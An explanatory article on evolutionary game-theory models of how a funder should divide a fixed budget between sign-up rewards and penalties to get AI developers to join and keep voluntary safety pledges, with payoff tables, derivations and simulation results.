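# Dividing a fixed budget between sign-up rewards and penalties for broken pledges: evolutionary game models and voluntary AI safety commitments

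## Pledges, incentives and evolutionary games

A voluntary safety pledge is a promise that AI developers make, without legal compulsion, to take certain precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Several large AI companies have signed such pledges. A regulator or industry consortium that wants a pledge to work must deal with developers that will not sign and with those that sign but then skip the promised work. Money can help with both problems. A sign-up reward goes to any developer that agrees to the pledge, whatever it does afterwards, while a penalty applies only to signatories that break the pledge. A small group of models from evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics with roots in biology, deals with how a funder should divide a limited budget between rewards and penalties.

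### Why the two uses compete

In an invented example, a funder has 10 units of money and there are ten developers. Three are refusers, whose joining cost (staff time, disclosure, lost flexibility) exceeds what they expect to gain from the pledge by 0.4 units. Five are false signatories, who would sign readily but would save 1 unit each by breaking the pledge. Two are compliers, who sign and keep their word regardless. The funder cannot tell in advance which developer is which, so it offers everyone the same terms. It also has to hold enough money to penalise every signatory, and each penalty costs the funder as much as it takes from the offender.

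Suppose the funder pays each of the ten developers 0.5 units to sign. All ten sign, but only 5 units remain for enforcement, or 0.5 per signatory. That is too little to deter a developer that saves 1 unit by cheating, and only two comply. If the funder instead keeps all 10 units for enforcement, seven developers sign, and all seven comply because the threatened penalty is more than 1 unit each. The other three don't sign, so they have no pledge to break. Getting all ten to sign and comply would take a little over 14 units, which is more than the funder has.

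In the models' notation, the per-capita budget u is 1 here, and the sign-up share α, the fraction of the budget spent on sign-up rewards, is 0.5 in the first plan and 0 in the second. The example leaves out an important factor, which is that whether a developer benefits from signing, or from complying, usually depends on what the other developers do. Modelling that dependence requires a game.

### The donation game and the public goods game

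In the donation game, each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people whose blood each contains a factor that the other lacks: giving blood costs the donor c and is worth b to the recipient. For AI developers, c could stand for the cost of a precaution and b for what others gain from it, for instance because an accident at one company would discredit them all. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, use b = 2 and c = 1 in their examples, which gives the row player these payoffs:

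| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more in either column, but two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 1 each. The game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers label the payoffs in that game R for mutual cooperation (1 here), T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (2), P for mutual defection (0) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (−1).

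The public goods game extends this to a group of G players. Each may put c into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. The dilemma exists when r lies between 1 and G. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) uses groups of five with r = 2 and c = 1. If all five contribute, each nets 1. If one holds back, the pot grows to 8 and each player receives 1.6, so the four contributors net 0.6 and the free-rider nets 1.6. Each unit a player contributes returns only r/G = 0.4 to that player, so contributing always leaves a player 0.6 worse off than holding back, however many others contribute.

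### Imitation in place of calculation

In classical game theory, players know the payoffs and work out their best reply. Evolutionary game theory grew out of biology, where the players are animals that do not reason this way, and became widely known through John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on animal conflict. The "evolution" can also be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the theory's weaker assumptions about rationality often suit social systems better than the classical ones.

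The models that bear on pledges mostly work like this. A population of N players, often 100, meet each other at random, and each has a strategy and earns an average payoff. From time to time a player A compares its payoff f_A with the payoff f_B of another player B, and copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adopted from statistical physics. The parameter β, the selection intensity, sets how much payoffs count. At β = 0 copying is a coin toss; at very high β the worse-off player always copies the better-off one. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, sets β = 0.1, in line with behavioural experiments. A player that earns 1 unit less than its model then copies it 52.5% of the time, and a player that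 earns 1 unit more still copies the worse strategy 47.5% of the time. The tilt is slight, though it adds up over many encounters. (Values of β do not carry over between papers without care: Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs over all its encounters, whereas Han averages them, so the same β means much weaker selection in Han's model.)

The evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. In the experiment reported in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, participants who could see their neighbours' earnings were more likely to switch to the action of a neighbour who earned more, but an earlier experiment found no support for imitation.

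If players only copied each other, everyone would eventually have the same strategy and the process would stop. The models therefore let players occasionally switch at random. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describe such a "mutation" in cultural terms as a slip in copying or a deliberate experiment. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next one appears. The population then spends nearly all its time in uniform states, so only the probabilities of moving between those states need to be computed. These probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the population spends in each strategy. In this literature, "70% cooperation" normally means that the population cooperates 70% of the time in the long run, not that 70%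 of developers are predicted to behave well.

For the donation game with b = 2, c = 1, N = 100 and β = 0.1, a lone defector among 99 cooperators takes over about one time in ten, and a lone cooperator among 99 defectors about four times in a million. Now let an institution add an amount θ to every cooperator's payoff, or take θ from every defector's, which changes the gap between them equally. Duong and Han's formula for the long-run share of cooperation then simplifies to

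share = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[(N − 1)(θ − c) − b]))

The takeover odds above and the shares below are an original calculation from their formulas, with a second column for a population the size of the funder's ten developers:

| Incentive θ | Cooperation, N = 100 | Cooperation, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 1.25 | 91% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 56% |

In the large population, the incentive has almost no effect until it roughly matches the cost of cooperating, and nearly all of its effect comes around that point. An institution that divides its money so that incentives are half the necessary size therefore gets far less than half the result. This is the main reason dividing a budget is delicate in these models. With ten players and the same β, chance matters much more than the incentive, so cooperation changes little as the incentive grows.

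The results of these models can depend on their assumptions about selection, imitation and mutation. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that the ranking of strategies may change with the selection intensity and the imitation rule. García and Traulsen studied mutation, which most models assume is equally likely between any two strategies. In their public goods game, players can abstain for a fixed payoff, and those who take part can punish defectors. Cooperators who punish come to dominate when mutation is uniform and selection is strong. If abstainers are less likely than others to try a new strategy, however, the population could spend most of its time abstaining. This is a concern for pledges because a company that has stayed out of an agreement may well be slow to try joining.

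### Evolutionary stability and risk dominance

Many papers use two shortcuts that avoid computing the whole distribution. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population in which everyone uses it can resist a few players who try something else. The payoff π(X, Y) is what X earns against Y. X is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every alternative Y, either π(X, X) > π(Y, X), or the two are equal and π(X, Y) > π(Y, Y). In the second case, newcomers do as well as residents against residents, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. In the donation game, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0, but cooperation is not stable because a lone defector among cooperators earns 2 while they earn 1.

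Two strategies can both be stable, and the ESS test then gives no hint of where a population is likely to end up. Risk dominance does. A risk-dominates B if a single A-player is more likely to take over a population of B-players than the reverse, and in a large population this holds when

π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B)

which amounts to A earning more than B when half the population plays each. The test is valid at any selection intensity, as *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* points out, although it presumes that mutations in both directions are equally likely.

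Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers can join a shared auditing scheme. A developer that joins earns 3 if its counterpart also joins and −2 if it does not, because it has then submitted to audits and got nothing in return. Staying out earns 1 either way. Both strategies are stable, because a lone outsider among joiners gets 1 while they get 3, and a lone joiner among outsiders gets −2 while they get 1. Adding each strategy's two payoffs gives 3 − 2 = 1 for joining and 1 + 1 = 2 for staying out, so staying out risk-dominates, even though everybody would be better off if everybody joined. A payment s to each joiner adds 2s to the total for joining, so any s above 0.5 makes joining risk-dominant. To make joining worthwhile for the first developer, the payment would have to exceed 3. A funder using this second criterion would therefore need to pay each joiner six times as much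 as one using risk dominance, but the risk-dominance criterion relies on a large population and a long run.

### Four instruments

A funder or regulator has four basic ways to change these payoffs, and they differ in whom they reach:

| Instrument | Complier | False signatory | Refuser who acts unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up reward | gains | gains | unaffected |
| Compliance reward | gains | unaffected | unaffected |
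| Penalty on signatories | unaffected | loses | unaffected |
| Penalty on everyone | unaffected | loses | loses |

A sign-up reward makes signing more attractive but doesn't change the difference in payoff between signatories that comply and those that don't. A penalty on signatories that break the pledge makes compliance more attractive to those who sign, but it doesn't encourage refusers to sign and may discourage developers that doubt they will comply. A compliance reward encourages both signing and complying, because only signatories that comply receive it. Compliance rewards and penalties on signatories together make up the compliance incentives, which share the budget left after sign-up rewards.

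If penalties apply to every company, none can avoid them by refusing to pledge, but enforcing them requires authority over companies that never agreed to anything. Such penalties may also punish the wrong conduct. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "honest" unsafe behaviour of developers who made no promise from the "dishonest" behaviour of those who broke one. They argue that punishing both does harm when the risk is low and fast development benefits society, and that a regulator can seldom measure the risk early on.

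The choice between sign-up rewards and penalties for broken pledges concerns the first and third instruments. Most of the literature instead compares rewards for cooperating with penalties for defecting. Chen and colleagues use a weight w, which looks much like α, to divide a fixed per-capita budget between rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. Their game has no pledge, and the institution can reach every defector. Their best policy rewards while cooperators are scarce and, if the two tools are equally efficient, switches to punishment once half the population cooperates. It gives no guidance on how much to spend on getting signatures. Later work has kept much the same focus. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) let an institution reward or punish any mix of cooperators, defectors and players who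 themselves reward or punish others, but their model has no pledge either.

Models with optional participation are closer to voluntary pledges. Sasaki (2013), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, found that penalties too weak to guarantee cooperation in a compulsory public goods game can secure it when players are free to stay out. But staying out of a game does not represent refusing a pledge well. A player who stays out typically receives a fixed payoff and does not affect the others, while an AI developer that declines to sign keeps building and selling models in the same market as those that signed. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, observe that work on incentives has mainly dealt with enforcement after an agreement is in place and has neglected how institutions allocate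 limited funds. In Han's earlier model, joining is a separate decision, and a single budget funds incentives for both sign-up and compliance.

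## The two-player model that divides one budget

Han's model adds a signing stage before the donation game. Two players each decide whether to sign a pledge to cooperate, and then they play. An institution can pay them for signing, and it can reward or penalise them afterwards according to whether they kept the pledge. Earlier models of pledges placed more of the burden on the players. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, for instance, the player who wants a deal proposes it and pays a personal cost to make it credible. In Han's model, a third party arranges the agreement and the two signatories split the cost of arranging it. The model also drops the assumption, found in some earlier work, that a cheated player can always collect compensation.

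### One encounter, step by step

Each player first decides separately whether to sign. The institution pays αu to each player who signs, even if the other refuses. If both sign, the pledge takes effect and they split the joining cost ε equally. They then cooperate or defect.

Under a reward scheme, the institution pays the remaining (1 − α)u to each player who kept the pledge, and under a penalty scheme, it takes (1 − α)u from each player who broke it. If either player refused to sign, there is no pledge to keep or break, so the institution does not reward or penalise either player for what they do in the game. Han studies the two schemes separately, so α always divides the budget between sign-up rewards and one kind of compliance incentive.

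A strategy has three parts: whether to sign, what to do if the pledge takes effect, and what to do if it does not. Han writes these as three letters. The first is A (accept) or N (not accept), and the other two are C (cooperate) or D (defect). That makes eight strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If the pledge takes effect | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | yes | cooperates | cooperates |
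| **ACD (complier)** | yes | cooperates | defects |
| ADC | yes | defects | cooperates |
| **ADD (false signatory)** | yes | defects | defects |
| NCC | no | would cooperate | cooperates |
| NCD | no | would cooperate | defects |
| NDC | no | would defect | cooperates |
| **NDD (refuser)** | no | would defect | defects |

The three strategies in bold matter most. ACC also keeps its pledges, but refusers exploit it because it cooperates with them too. The strategies that cooperate only when there is no pledge (ADC and NDC) have few advantages. NCD and NDD both refuse to sign and differ only in what they would do under a pledge, so they behave identically unless a player signs by accident.

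A complier in this model cooperates only with players who have also signed and defects against everyone else. This protects it from refusers but not from false signatories, which it cannot recognise until the game is over.

### The payoffs

It helps to write p = αu for the sign-up reward and q = (1 − α)u for the compliance incentive, so that p + q = u. With b and c as in the donation game, the row player's payoffs are:

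| | Against a complier | Against a false signatory | Against a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complier** | b − c − ε/2 + p, *plus q under rewards* | −c − ε/2 + p, *plus q under rewards* | p |
| **False signatory** | b − ε/2 + p, *minus q under penalties* | −ε/2 + p, *minus q under penalties* | p |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens when a signatory meets a refuser. The signatory collects the sign-up reward but pays no joining cost, because no pledge takes effect. Both players then defect, leaving the signatory with a payoff of p. Any positive sign-up reward therefore puts the first signatory ahead in a population of refusers. This advantage is the same for compliers and false signatories, and the institution cannot tell them apart by their signatures.

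The joining cost does not separate the complier from the false signatory either, because both pay the same ε/2. By contrast, *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation* (Holdahl and Wu, 2026) studies an entry fee that an institution sets so that conditional cooperators will pay it and non-cooperators won't. This works because conditional cooperators in that model get a psychological benefit that other players lack. In Han's model, all players care about the same payoffs, and only q affects the complier and the false signatory differently.

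### When compliers win

The conditions in this part are an original derivation from Han's payoff tables. They use the large-population test for risk dominance, which adds up what each strategy earns against itself and against its rival. For compliers against false signatories under penalties, the test is

(b − c − ε/2 + p) + (−c − ε/2 + p) > (b − ε/2 + p − q) + (−ε/2 + p − q)

The joining cost and the sign-up reward appear twice on each side and cancel. What remains is

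**q > c**

Under rewards, q moves to the left-hand side with a plus sign, but the compliance incentive must still exceed the cost of cooperating, c, however large the sign-up reward is. A false signatory gains c by breaking the pledge whatever its counterpart does, so breaking it remains profitable if the incentive is smaller than c.

Refusers earn nothing in every encounter, so compliers beat them when the sum of the complier's two payoffs is positive:

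- under penalties: **2p > ε/2 − (b − c)**
- under rewards: **2p + q > ε/2 − (b − c)**

The right-hand side is what a complier loses, before any incentives, when it meets another complier. It equals the complier's half of the joining cost minus its net gain from mutual cooperation. If the gain is larger than that half of the cost, the right-hand side is negative and compliers do better than refusers without incentives.

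A complier receives the sign-up reward in every encounter, but when half the population signs, it receives the compliance reward in only half of its encounters. A unit of sign-up reward therefore counts twice as much as a unit of compliance reward in drawing in refusers. A penalty doesn't draw them in, because neither compliers nor refusers ever incur it.

With b = 2, c = 1, a per-capita budget u of 2 and a joining cost ε of 4, each signatory pays 2 to join and gains 1 from mutual cooperation, so the right-hand side is 1. Under penalties, the sign-up reward must exceed 0.5, so α must be above 0.25. The penalty must exceed 1, so α must be below 0.5. Compliers therefore beat both rivals only if the institution spends between a quarter and a half of its budget on sign-up rewards.

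Under rewards, the upper limit is still 0.5, but there is no lower limit. When α = 0, the whole budget goes to compliance rewards and q = 2, which is enough to outweigh both the cost of cooperating and the loss from joining.

The same conditions give the smallest budget at which any split can work. For b = 2 and c = 1, the per-capita budget must exceed these amounts:

| Joining cost ε | Penalties, no sign-up reward | Penalties, best split | Rewards, no sign-up reward | Rewards, best split |
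|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | impossible | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | impossible | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | impossible | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | impossible | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |

Once the joining cost ε exceeds 2, a penalty scheme without sign-up rewards cannot make compliers beat refusers at any budget. A reward scheme can do this without sign-up rewards, which lower the required budget only when ε is very high. The share of the minimum budget spent on sign-up rewards rises with ε. Under penalties, it is 20% at ε = 3, a third at ε = 4 and 60% at ε = 8.

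### When sign-up money attracts false signatories

If the institution pays too much for signatures, it will get them from players who have no intention of complying. Applying the same test to false signatories and refusers shows when this happens. False signatories beat refusers when

- under rewards: **2p > ε/2**
- under penalties: **2p > ε/2 + q**

A false signatory that meets a refuser keeps the sign-up reward and pays nothing. When two false signatories meet, both pay the joining cost and neither gains anything from cooperation. Empty signatures therefore become more attractive as the joining cost falls. With ε = 0.4, a reward scheme attracts false signatories once the sign-up reward exceeds 0.1.

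Penalties offer some protection against false signatories that rewards don't. Under a reward scheme, neither a false signatory nor a refuser receives q, whereas under a penalty scheme, only the false signatory loses q. In the example with u = 2 and ε = 4, false signatories start to beat refusers at α = 0.5 under rewards, but only at α = 0.67 under penalties.

Between 0.5 and 0.67, a penalty scheme produces a cycle. Compliers beat refusers, because the sign-up reward makes signing worthwhile. False signatories beat compliers, because the penalty is too small to make them comply. But it is large enough to make signing falsely worse than refusing, so refusers beat false signatories. No strategy wins outright, and the amount of cooperation depends on how long the population stays at each point of the cycle, which cannot be worked out from the pairwise conditions.

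### What the simulations found

Han's simulations include all eight strategies in a population of 100, with per-capita budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2. The best α rises with the joining cost. Sign-up rewards help penalty schemes more than reward schemes, and they do not help when the budget and the joining cost are both small. If the institution raises α above its best value, false signatories spread and cooperation falls. Han reports that when the budget is sufficient, rewarding compliance promotes cooperation better than punishing non-compliance, and spending part of the budget on sign-up rewards can raise cooperation significantly with either approach.

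The pairwise conditions explain most of this pattern. A costlier pledge needs a larger sign-up reward to draw in refusers. A compliance reward already draws them in, so sign-up money is less useful in a reward scheme. When joining costs little, refusers are a minor obstacle, and an institution with a small budget does better to spend it all on compliance.

But the conditions do not determine the best α. With a budget of 0.5, the compliance incentive cannot exceed c = 1. With a budget of 1, it can equal c, but only when α is 0. Neither budget therefore meets the pairwise conditions at any joining cost, whatever the split. The split still matters in the simulations, because compliers can dominate the population for long periods before false signatories eventually displace them. A larger sign-up reward brings compliers back sooner after each collapse into refusal.

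A smaller calculation, made here with only the complier, the false signatory and the refuser, shows how this works in the example above (b = 2, c = 1, u = 2, ε = 4). It uses Han's population size of 100 and selection intensity β of 0.1, and assumes that new strategies appear rarely. The figures are the long-run share of time in which the whole population complies:

| Sign-up share α | Penalty scheme | Reward scheme |
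|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 51% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 1% |

Under penalties, the best of these splits lies inside the predicted range of 0.25 to 0.5, but compliance is still common just above that range. At α = 0.6, the penalty is only 0.8 and false signatories beat compliers, but the population still complies two-thirds of the time because of the cycle described above, in which refusers displace false signatories and compliers then displace refusers. At α = 0.75, false signatories beat both compliers and refusers, and they dominate the population 89% of the time.

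The reward scheme is better at low values of α and worse at high ones. At α = 0.6, false signatories already hold the population 71% of the time, because nothing pushes them back towards refusal. So a funder that is unsure how much its compliance incentive will weigh with developers faces different risks under the two schemes. With penalties, spending too little on sign-up leaves it with almost no signatories. With rewards, spending too much leaves it with signatories that mostly cheat. (These figures would change with all eight strategies in play, and with a different β.)

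Another reason for caution about the pairwise test applies only to penalty schemes with costly pledges. At α = 0.4 in the example, a complier earns 0.8 when it meets a refuser and −0.2 when it meets another complier, so signing is attractive while few others sign but unattractive once nearly everyone does. If payoffs alone drove behaviour, the population would settle at about 80% compliers and 20% refusers. Han's method leaves out this mixture because it counts only uniform populations. The omission does little harm under weak selection, where chance soon breaks up the mixture, but under strong selection the mixture could last a long time.

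### The parameter scan and signing errors

Because simulations cover only the settings that someone chooses to run, Han adds a numerical scan of 859,551 parameter settings to compare the strategies in far more cases than fit in a graph. The scan guards against conclusions that hold only for a few particular settings. But the share of settings in which a result holds is not the probability that it holds for a real pledge. The share depends on the range of values scanned, and nobody knows how likely a real pledge is to fall in any part of that range.

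If players never make mistakes, compliance cannot be strictly stable at any setting. In a population of compliers (ACD), everybody signs and the pledge always takes effect. A newcomer with the strategy ACC also signs and cooperates. It differs from the compliers only in that it would cooperate without a pledge, and that situation never arises. The two strategies therefore earn the same against each other and against themselves, whereas an evolutionarily stable strategy must earn more than the newcomer against at least one of the two.

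Because of this tie, selection doesn't act against ACC, so it can spread by chance. In a population of 100, a single ACC player has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Refusers can then spread, because a refuser that meets an ACC player receives b = 2 and gives nothing, while the ACC player gets −1 plus its sign-up reward. Compliers keep refusers out by defecting against non-signatories, but a population without refusers can lose this behavior by chance.

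Suppose that each player's decision to sign goes wrong 1% of the time. A pledge between two willing signatories then fails to take effect in about 2% of encounters. In those encounters, an ACC player cooperates with a complier that defects, and loses c. With these errors, compliers do strictly better than ACC players, though only by about 0.02 per encounter. This is why mistakes in deciding whether to participate favour the stability of compliance in Han's model.

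How much errors help depends on how often they occur. In a further original calculation for a population of 100 with β = 0.1, the chance that a single ACC player takes over a population of compliers falls from 1% without errors to 0.9% with an error rate of 1%, and to about 0.3% with an error rate of 10%. At the 10% rate, however, nearly one intended pledge in five fails to take effect. Including errors therefore does more to settle a technical question about stability than to provide a way of improving pledges. The result supports a rule that signatories should not extend the benefits of a pledge to non-signatories, even if nearly everyone has signed and the rule seems unnecessary. It is not a reason for a regulator to make signing unreliable.

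Signing errors are also not enough by themselves, because a population of compliers must still resist a few false signatories, which requires q > c, and a few refusers. When nearly everyone complies, a complier earns b − c − ε/2 + p under penalties, and this must be positive. The requirement on p is twice as strict as in the risk-dominance test, because a rare refuser meets only compliers and there are hardly any encounters in which a complier collects p without paying to join. In the worked example, p and q would both have to exceed 1, which no split of the budget of 2 allows. Under penalties, compliers can therefore be risk-dominant against each rival but not stable against refusers, with or without signing errors. Under rewards, a complier in the same population earns 1 at any split, and refusers cannot invade.

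### Is participation "as important" as compliance?

According to the subtitle of Han's paper, ensuring participation is as important as enhancing compliance. The results support this in one sense, because neither penalties nor sign-up rewards work alone when the pledge is expensive. In the three-strategy calculation, penalties with no sign-up reward produce compliance 1% of the time. Spending everything on sign-up rewards does even worse, because every signatory then gains by cheating.

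The claim is too strong in other senses. The two uses need not get equal shares of the budget. In the worked example, the institution needs more than 1 unit per player for penalties and more than 0.5 for sign-up rewards. If the cost of joining is low, it may need no sign-up rewards at all, but it always needs a compliance incentive larger than c for compliers to do better than false signatories. Under a reward scheme, paying for compliance is often enough to secure participation too. A fairer summary would be that participation can be a separate obstacle, which penalties do not remove.

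A later extension of the model also shows that participation alone can do little to produce cooperation. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players leave the game after signing and take a fixed payoff. This option makes players slightly more willing to sign, but without incentives, if signing has even a small cost, most players leave and cooperation falls to almost nothing. Song and Han then compare a strict rule, which rewards only signatories that cooperate, with a flexible rule, which rewards any signatory that does not defect. Under the flexible rule, some players sign, leave and collect the reward. The strict rule produces more cooperation because players who leave get no reward.

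In AI safety, the equivalent of leaving might be signing a pledge about testing a certain type of model and then not building that type. Whether the funder should pay for this depends on its goal. The flexible rule sometimes leaves players better off overall, particularly when leaving has a high payoff and the incentive budget is 0.5 or less.

Han's case for dividing the budget also depends on two assumptions about the institution. Ogbo, Han and colleagues later described the model's assumptions as idealised.

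**Equal cost-efficiency.** In the model, a unit of budget adds 1 to the payoff of a player that the institution rewards, or takes 1 from a player that it penalises. This makes q mean the same thing in both schemes, and it is convenient for the algebra. Chen and colleagues point out that rewards and penalties of equal size stop being equivalent once the cost of running the scheme counts, since rewarding many cooperators or penalising many defectors can be very expensive or can stretch a limited budget too thin. (What an institution actually spends under each scheme also differs, because it pays for a penalty only when someone breaks the pledge.)

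The best split is sensitive to this assumption. If imposing a penalty of 1 costs the institution 1.5 units, perhaps because offenders go to court, the penalty in the worked example exceeds c only when α is below 0.25. Drawing in refusers still requires α above 0.25, so no split works. If a penalty of 1 costs only half a unit, the workable range widens to between 0.25 and 0.75, and the institution can afford a much larger sign-up reward. A funder therefore can't take the best α from the published model without knowing what its own penalties cost.

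The institution in Han's model always knows who kept the pledge. If it detected a broken pledge only with probability d, the expected difference between complying and cheating would shrink from q to dq, and the condition q > c would become q > c/d. This holds for rewards as well, because an undetected false signatory collects the compliance reward.

In the worked example, a detection rate of 80% lowers the upper limit on α from 0.5 to 0.375. The workable range disappears when the detection rate falls to two-thirds under penalties, or to one half under rewards. At one half, spending the whole budget on compliance rewards only equals the gain from cheating. Imperfect detection therefore makes it better to move money from sign-up rewards to compliance, or to better monitoring, which Han's budget does not include.

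Work on other games supports the direction of this effect. In *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (2015), a population spends more time in full cooperation when monitoring is more likely. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) models players who build reputations and finds that cooperation is harder to maintain when defection is hard to detect, although punishment still helps. Neither game has a pledge or a budget to divide, so they do not show how large the shift would be.

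A more basic difficulty with the institution's aim is that sign-up rewards are most useful, in this part of the model, when the pledge leaves the people who sign it worse off. Under penalties, the pairwise conditions require a sign-up reward only if ε/2 exceeds b − c. Two players who sign and comply are then worse off, before any incentives, than two who refuse and defect. In the worked example, each gives up 2 to join and gains 1 from cooperation, and the institution's money induces them to join anyway.

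*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) argues that an incentive scheme can raise cooperation while lowering total welfare, so maximising cooperation is a poor goal by itself. In Song and Han's extension of Han's model, for example, a high joining cost can cause a net loss to the population even though cooperation is the dominant behaviour. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) therefore looks for the incentives that maximise welfare, in donation and public goods games without a pledge.

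Safety pledges that leave signatories worse off can still be worth funding. The benefit b in the donation game goes only to the other player, but most of those who would gain from safer AI are not developers and do not appear in the model. If they gain more than the signatories lose, a funder has good reason to cover the loss. Their gain has to be estimated separately, because the model can only show how to divide a budget to get more developers to sign and comply, and it assumes that their compliance is worth the money.

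## Technology choice and group pledges

Han's conclusions come from a game in which breaking a pledge always saves a player the same amount, c, and the pledge takes effect only if everyone signs. In many real agreements, the gain from cheating can depend on what the other party does, and a pledge among several companies may go ahead even if some stay out. Ogbo and colleagues keep Han's divided budget but change the game. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, still study a cooperation problem, but among groups of players.

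### Two firms that pledge to differ

In the technology game, two firms sell in the same market, and each adopts either a high-benefit or a low-benefit technology at a cost of 1. If they choose differently, each gets the full benefit of its technology. If they choose the same one, they compete for the same customers and each gets only a fraction m of the benefit. (Ogbo and colleagues call this fraction α and the sign-up share γ. Here α remains the sign-up share.)

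The low technology has a benefit of 2. The high technology has a benefit of 6 in the first parameter set and 3 in the second. With m = 0.5, the row firm's payoffs are:

| | Game 1, other high | Game 1, other low | Game 2, other high | Game 2, other low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Low** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pledge commits the two firms to adopt different technologies, and the firm that adopts the high technology compensates the other so that both earn the same. After paying half of a joining cost of 1, each firm gets 2.5 in Game 1 and 1 in Game 2. Without a pledge, two firms that both chose the high technology would each get 2 in Game 1 and 0.5 in Game 2, so each firm gets 0.5 more in either game when both keep the pledge.

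A false signatory uses its usual technology whatever it has promised. If it usually uses the high technology, it keeps the better part of the market and pays no compensation. If it usually uses the low technology, it can pass for a complier, because an honest counterpart adopts the high technology and compensates the false signatory. The institution then rewards the false signatory along with the genuine compliers.

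Ogbo and colleagues simulate a population of 100 with β = 0.1 and measure how often firms coordinate, meaning that they adopt different technologies. With a per-capita budget u of 1, the sign-up share has these effects:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewards for compliance** | low, and falls towards zero as α rises | close to its maximum until α is about 0.9, then falls |
| **Penalties for breaking the pledge** | very low, with a slight rise near α = 0.2 | rises to a peak near α = 0.6, then drops sharply |

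They explain the contrast by describing Game 1 as the one with strong built-in incentives to coordinate, which seems inconsistent with the payoffs. In Game 1, the high technology earns more whatever the other firm does, so no firm would choose the low one unless it expected compensation. In Game 2, a firm whose rival has the high technology is better off with the low one even without compensation.

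The temptation to cheat explains the results better. A firm that breaks the pledge and takes the high technology against a complier gets 4.5 instead of 2.5 in Game 1, but only 1.5 instead of 1 in Game 2. If the other firm also cheats, breaking the pledge gains 1 in Game 1 but loses 0.5 in Game 2. In an original calculation from these payoffs, using the large-population test for risk dominance, compliers beat false signatories when the compliance incentive q exceeds 1.5 in Game 1 and zero in Game 2. A budget of 1 is therefore too small for Game 1 however the institution divides it, while almost any division leaves enough for compliance in Game 2.

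The same test shows why penalties need to be combined with sign-up rewards in Game 2 and compliance rewards don't. Some compliers would choose the low technology if no pledge took effect, and refusers with the high technology do well against them. These compliers can resist the refusers only if twice the sign-up reward, plus the compliance reward if there is one, exceeds 0.5. A reward scheme meets this condition at every α, but a penalty scheme meets it only when α is above 0.25.

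Part of Han's result therefore holds when the game changes. Sign-up money again helps penalty schemes more than reward schemes, and too much of it again ruins compliance. But under penalties, the best share rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6 when only the benefit of one technology changes. Under rewards, the best share in Game 1 is zero. A funder can't assume that the best α for one kind of agreement is also best for another.

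### Do rewards always do better?

Ogbo and colleagues state in their abstract that rewarding compliance "consistently yields greater coordination success" than punishing non-compliance. Rewards do lead throughout their comparison of different budgets, but that comparison sets α to zero. Penalties are weakest at that setting because nothing in the scheme encourages refusers to pledge.

The results are more mixed when the sign-up share (α) and the budget (u) vary together. In much of Game 1, penalties do better than rewards, by up to 0.075 (on a scale where 1 is full coordination) at u ≈ 0.9 and α ≈ 0.3, while rewards lead by at most 0.015. In Game 2, rewards lead over a wider range of values and by as much as 0.31, at u ≈ 1 and α ≈ 0.1, but penalties lead by 0.11 at u ≈ 0.9 and α ≈ 0.6. Rewards therefore produced less than 89% coordination at that last point, so they were not close to full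 coordination everywhere.

Rewards are safer when the institution spends little on sign-up, and their largest lead over penalties is bigger than any lead penalties have over them. When the share of the budget spent on sign-up is well chosen, penalties can match or slightly beat rewards. The two-player donation game showed much the same pattern when joining was expensive.

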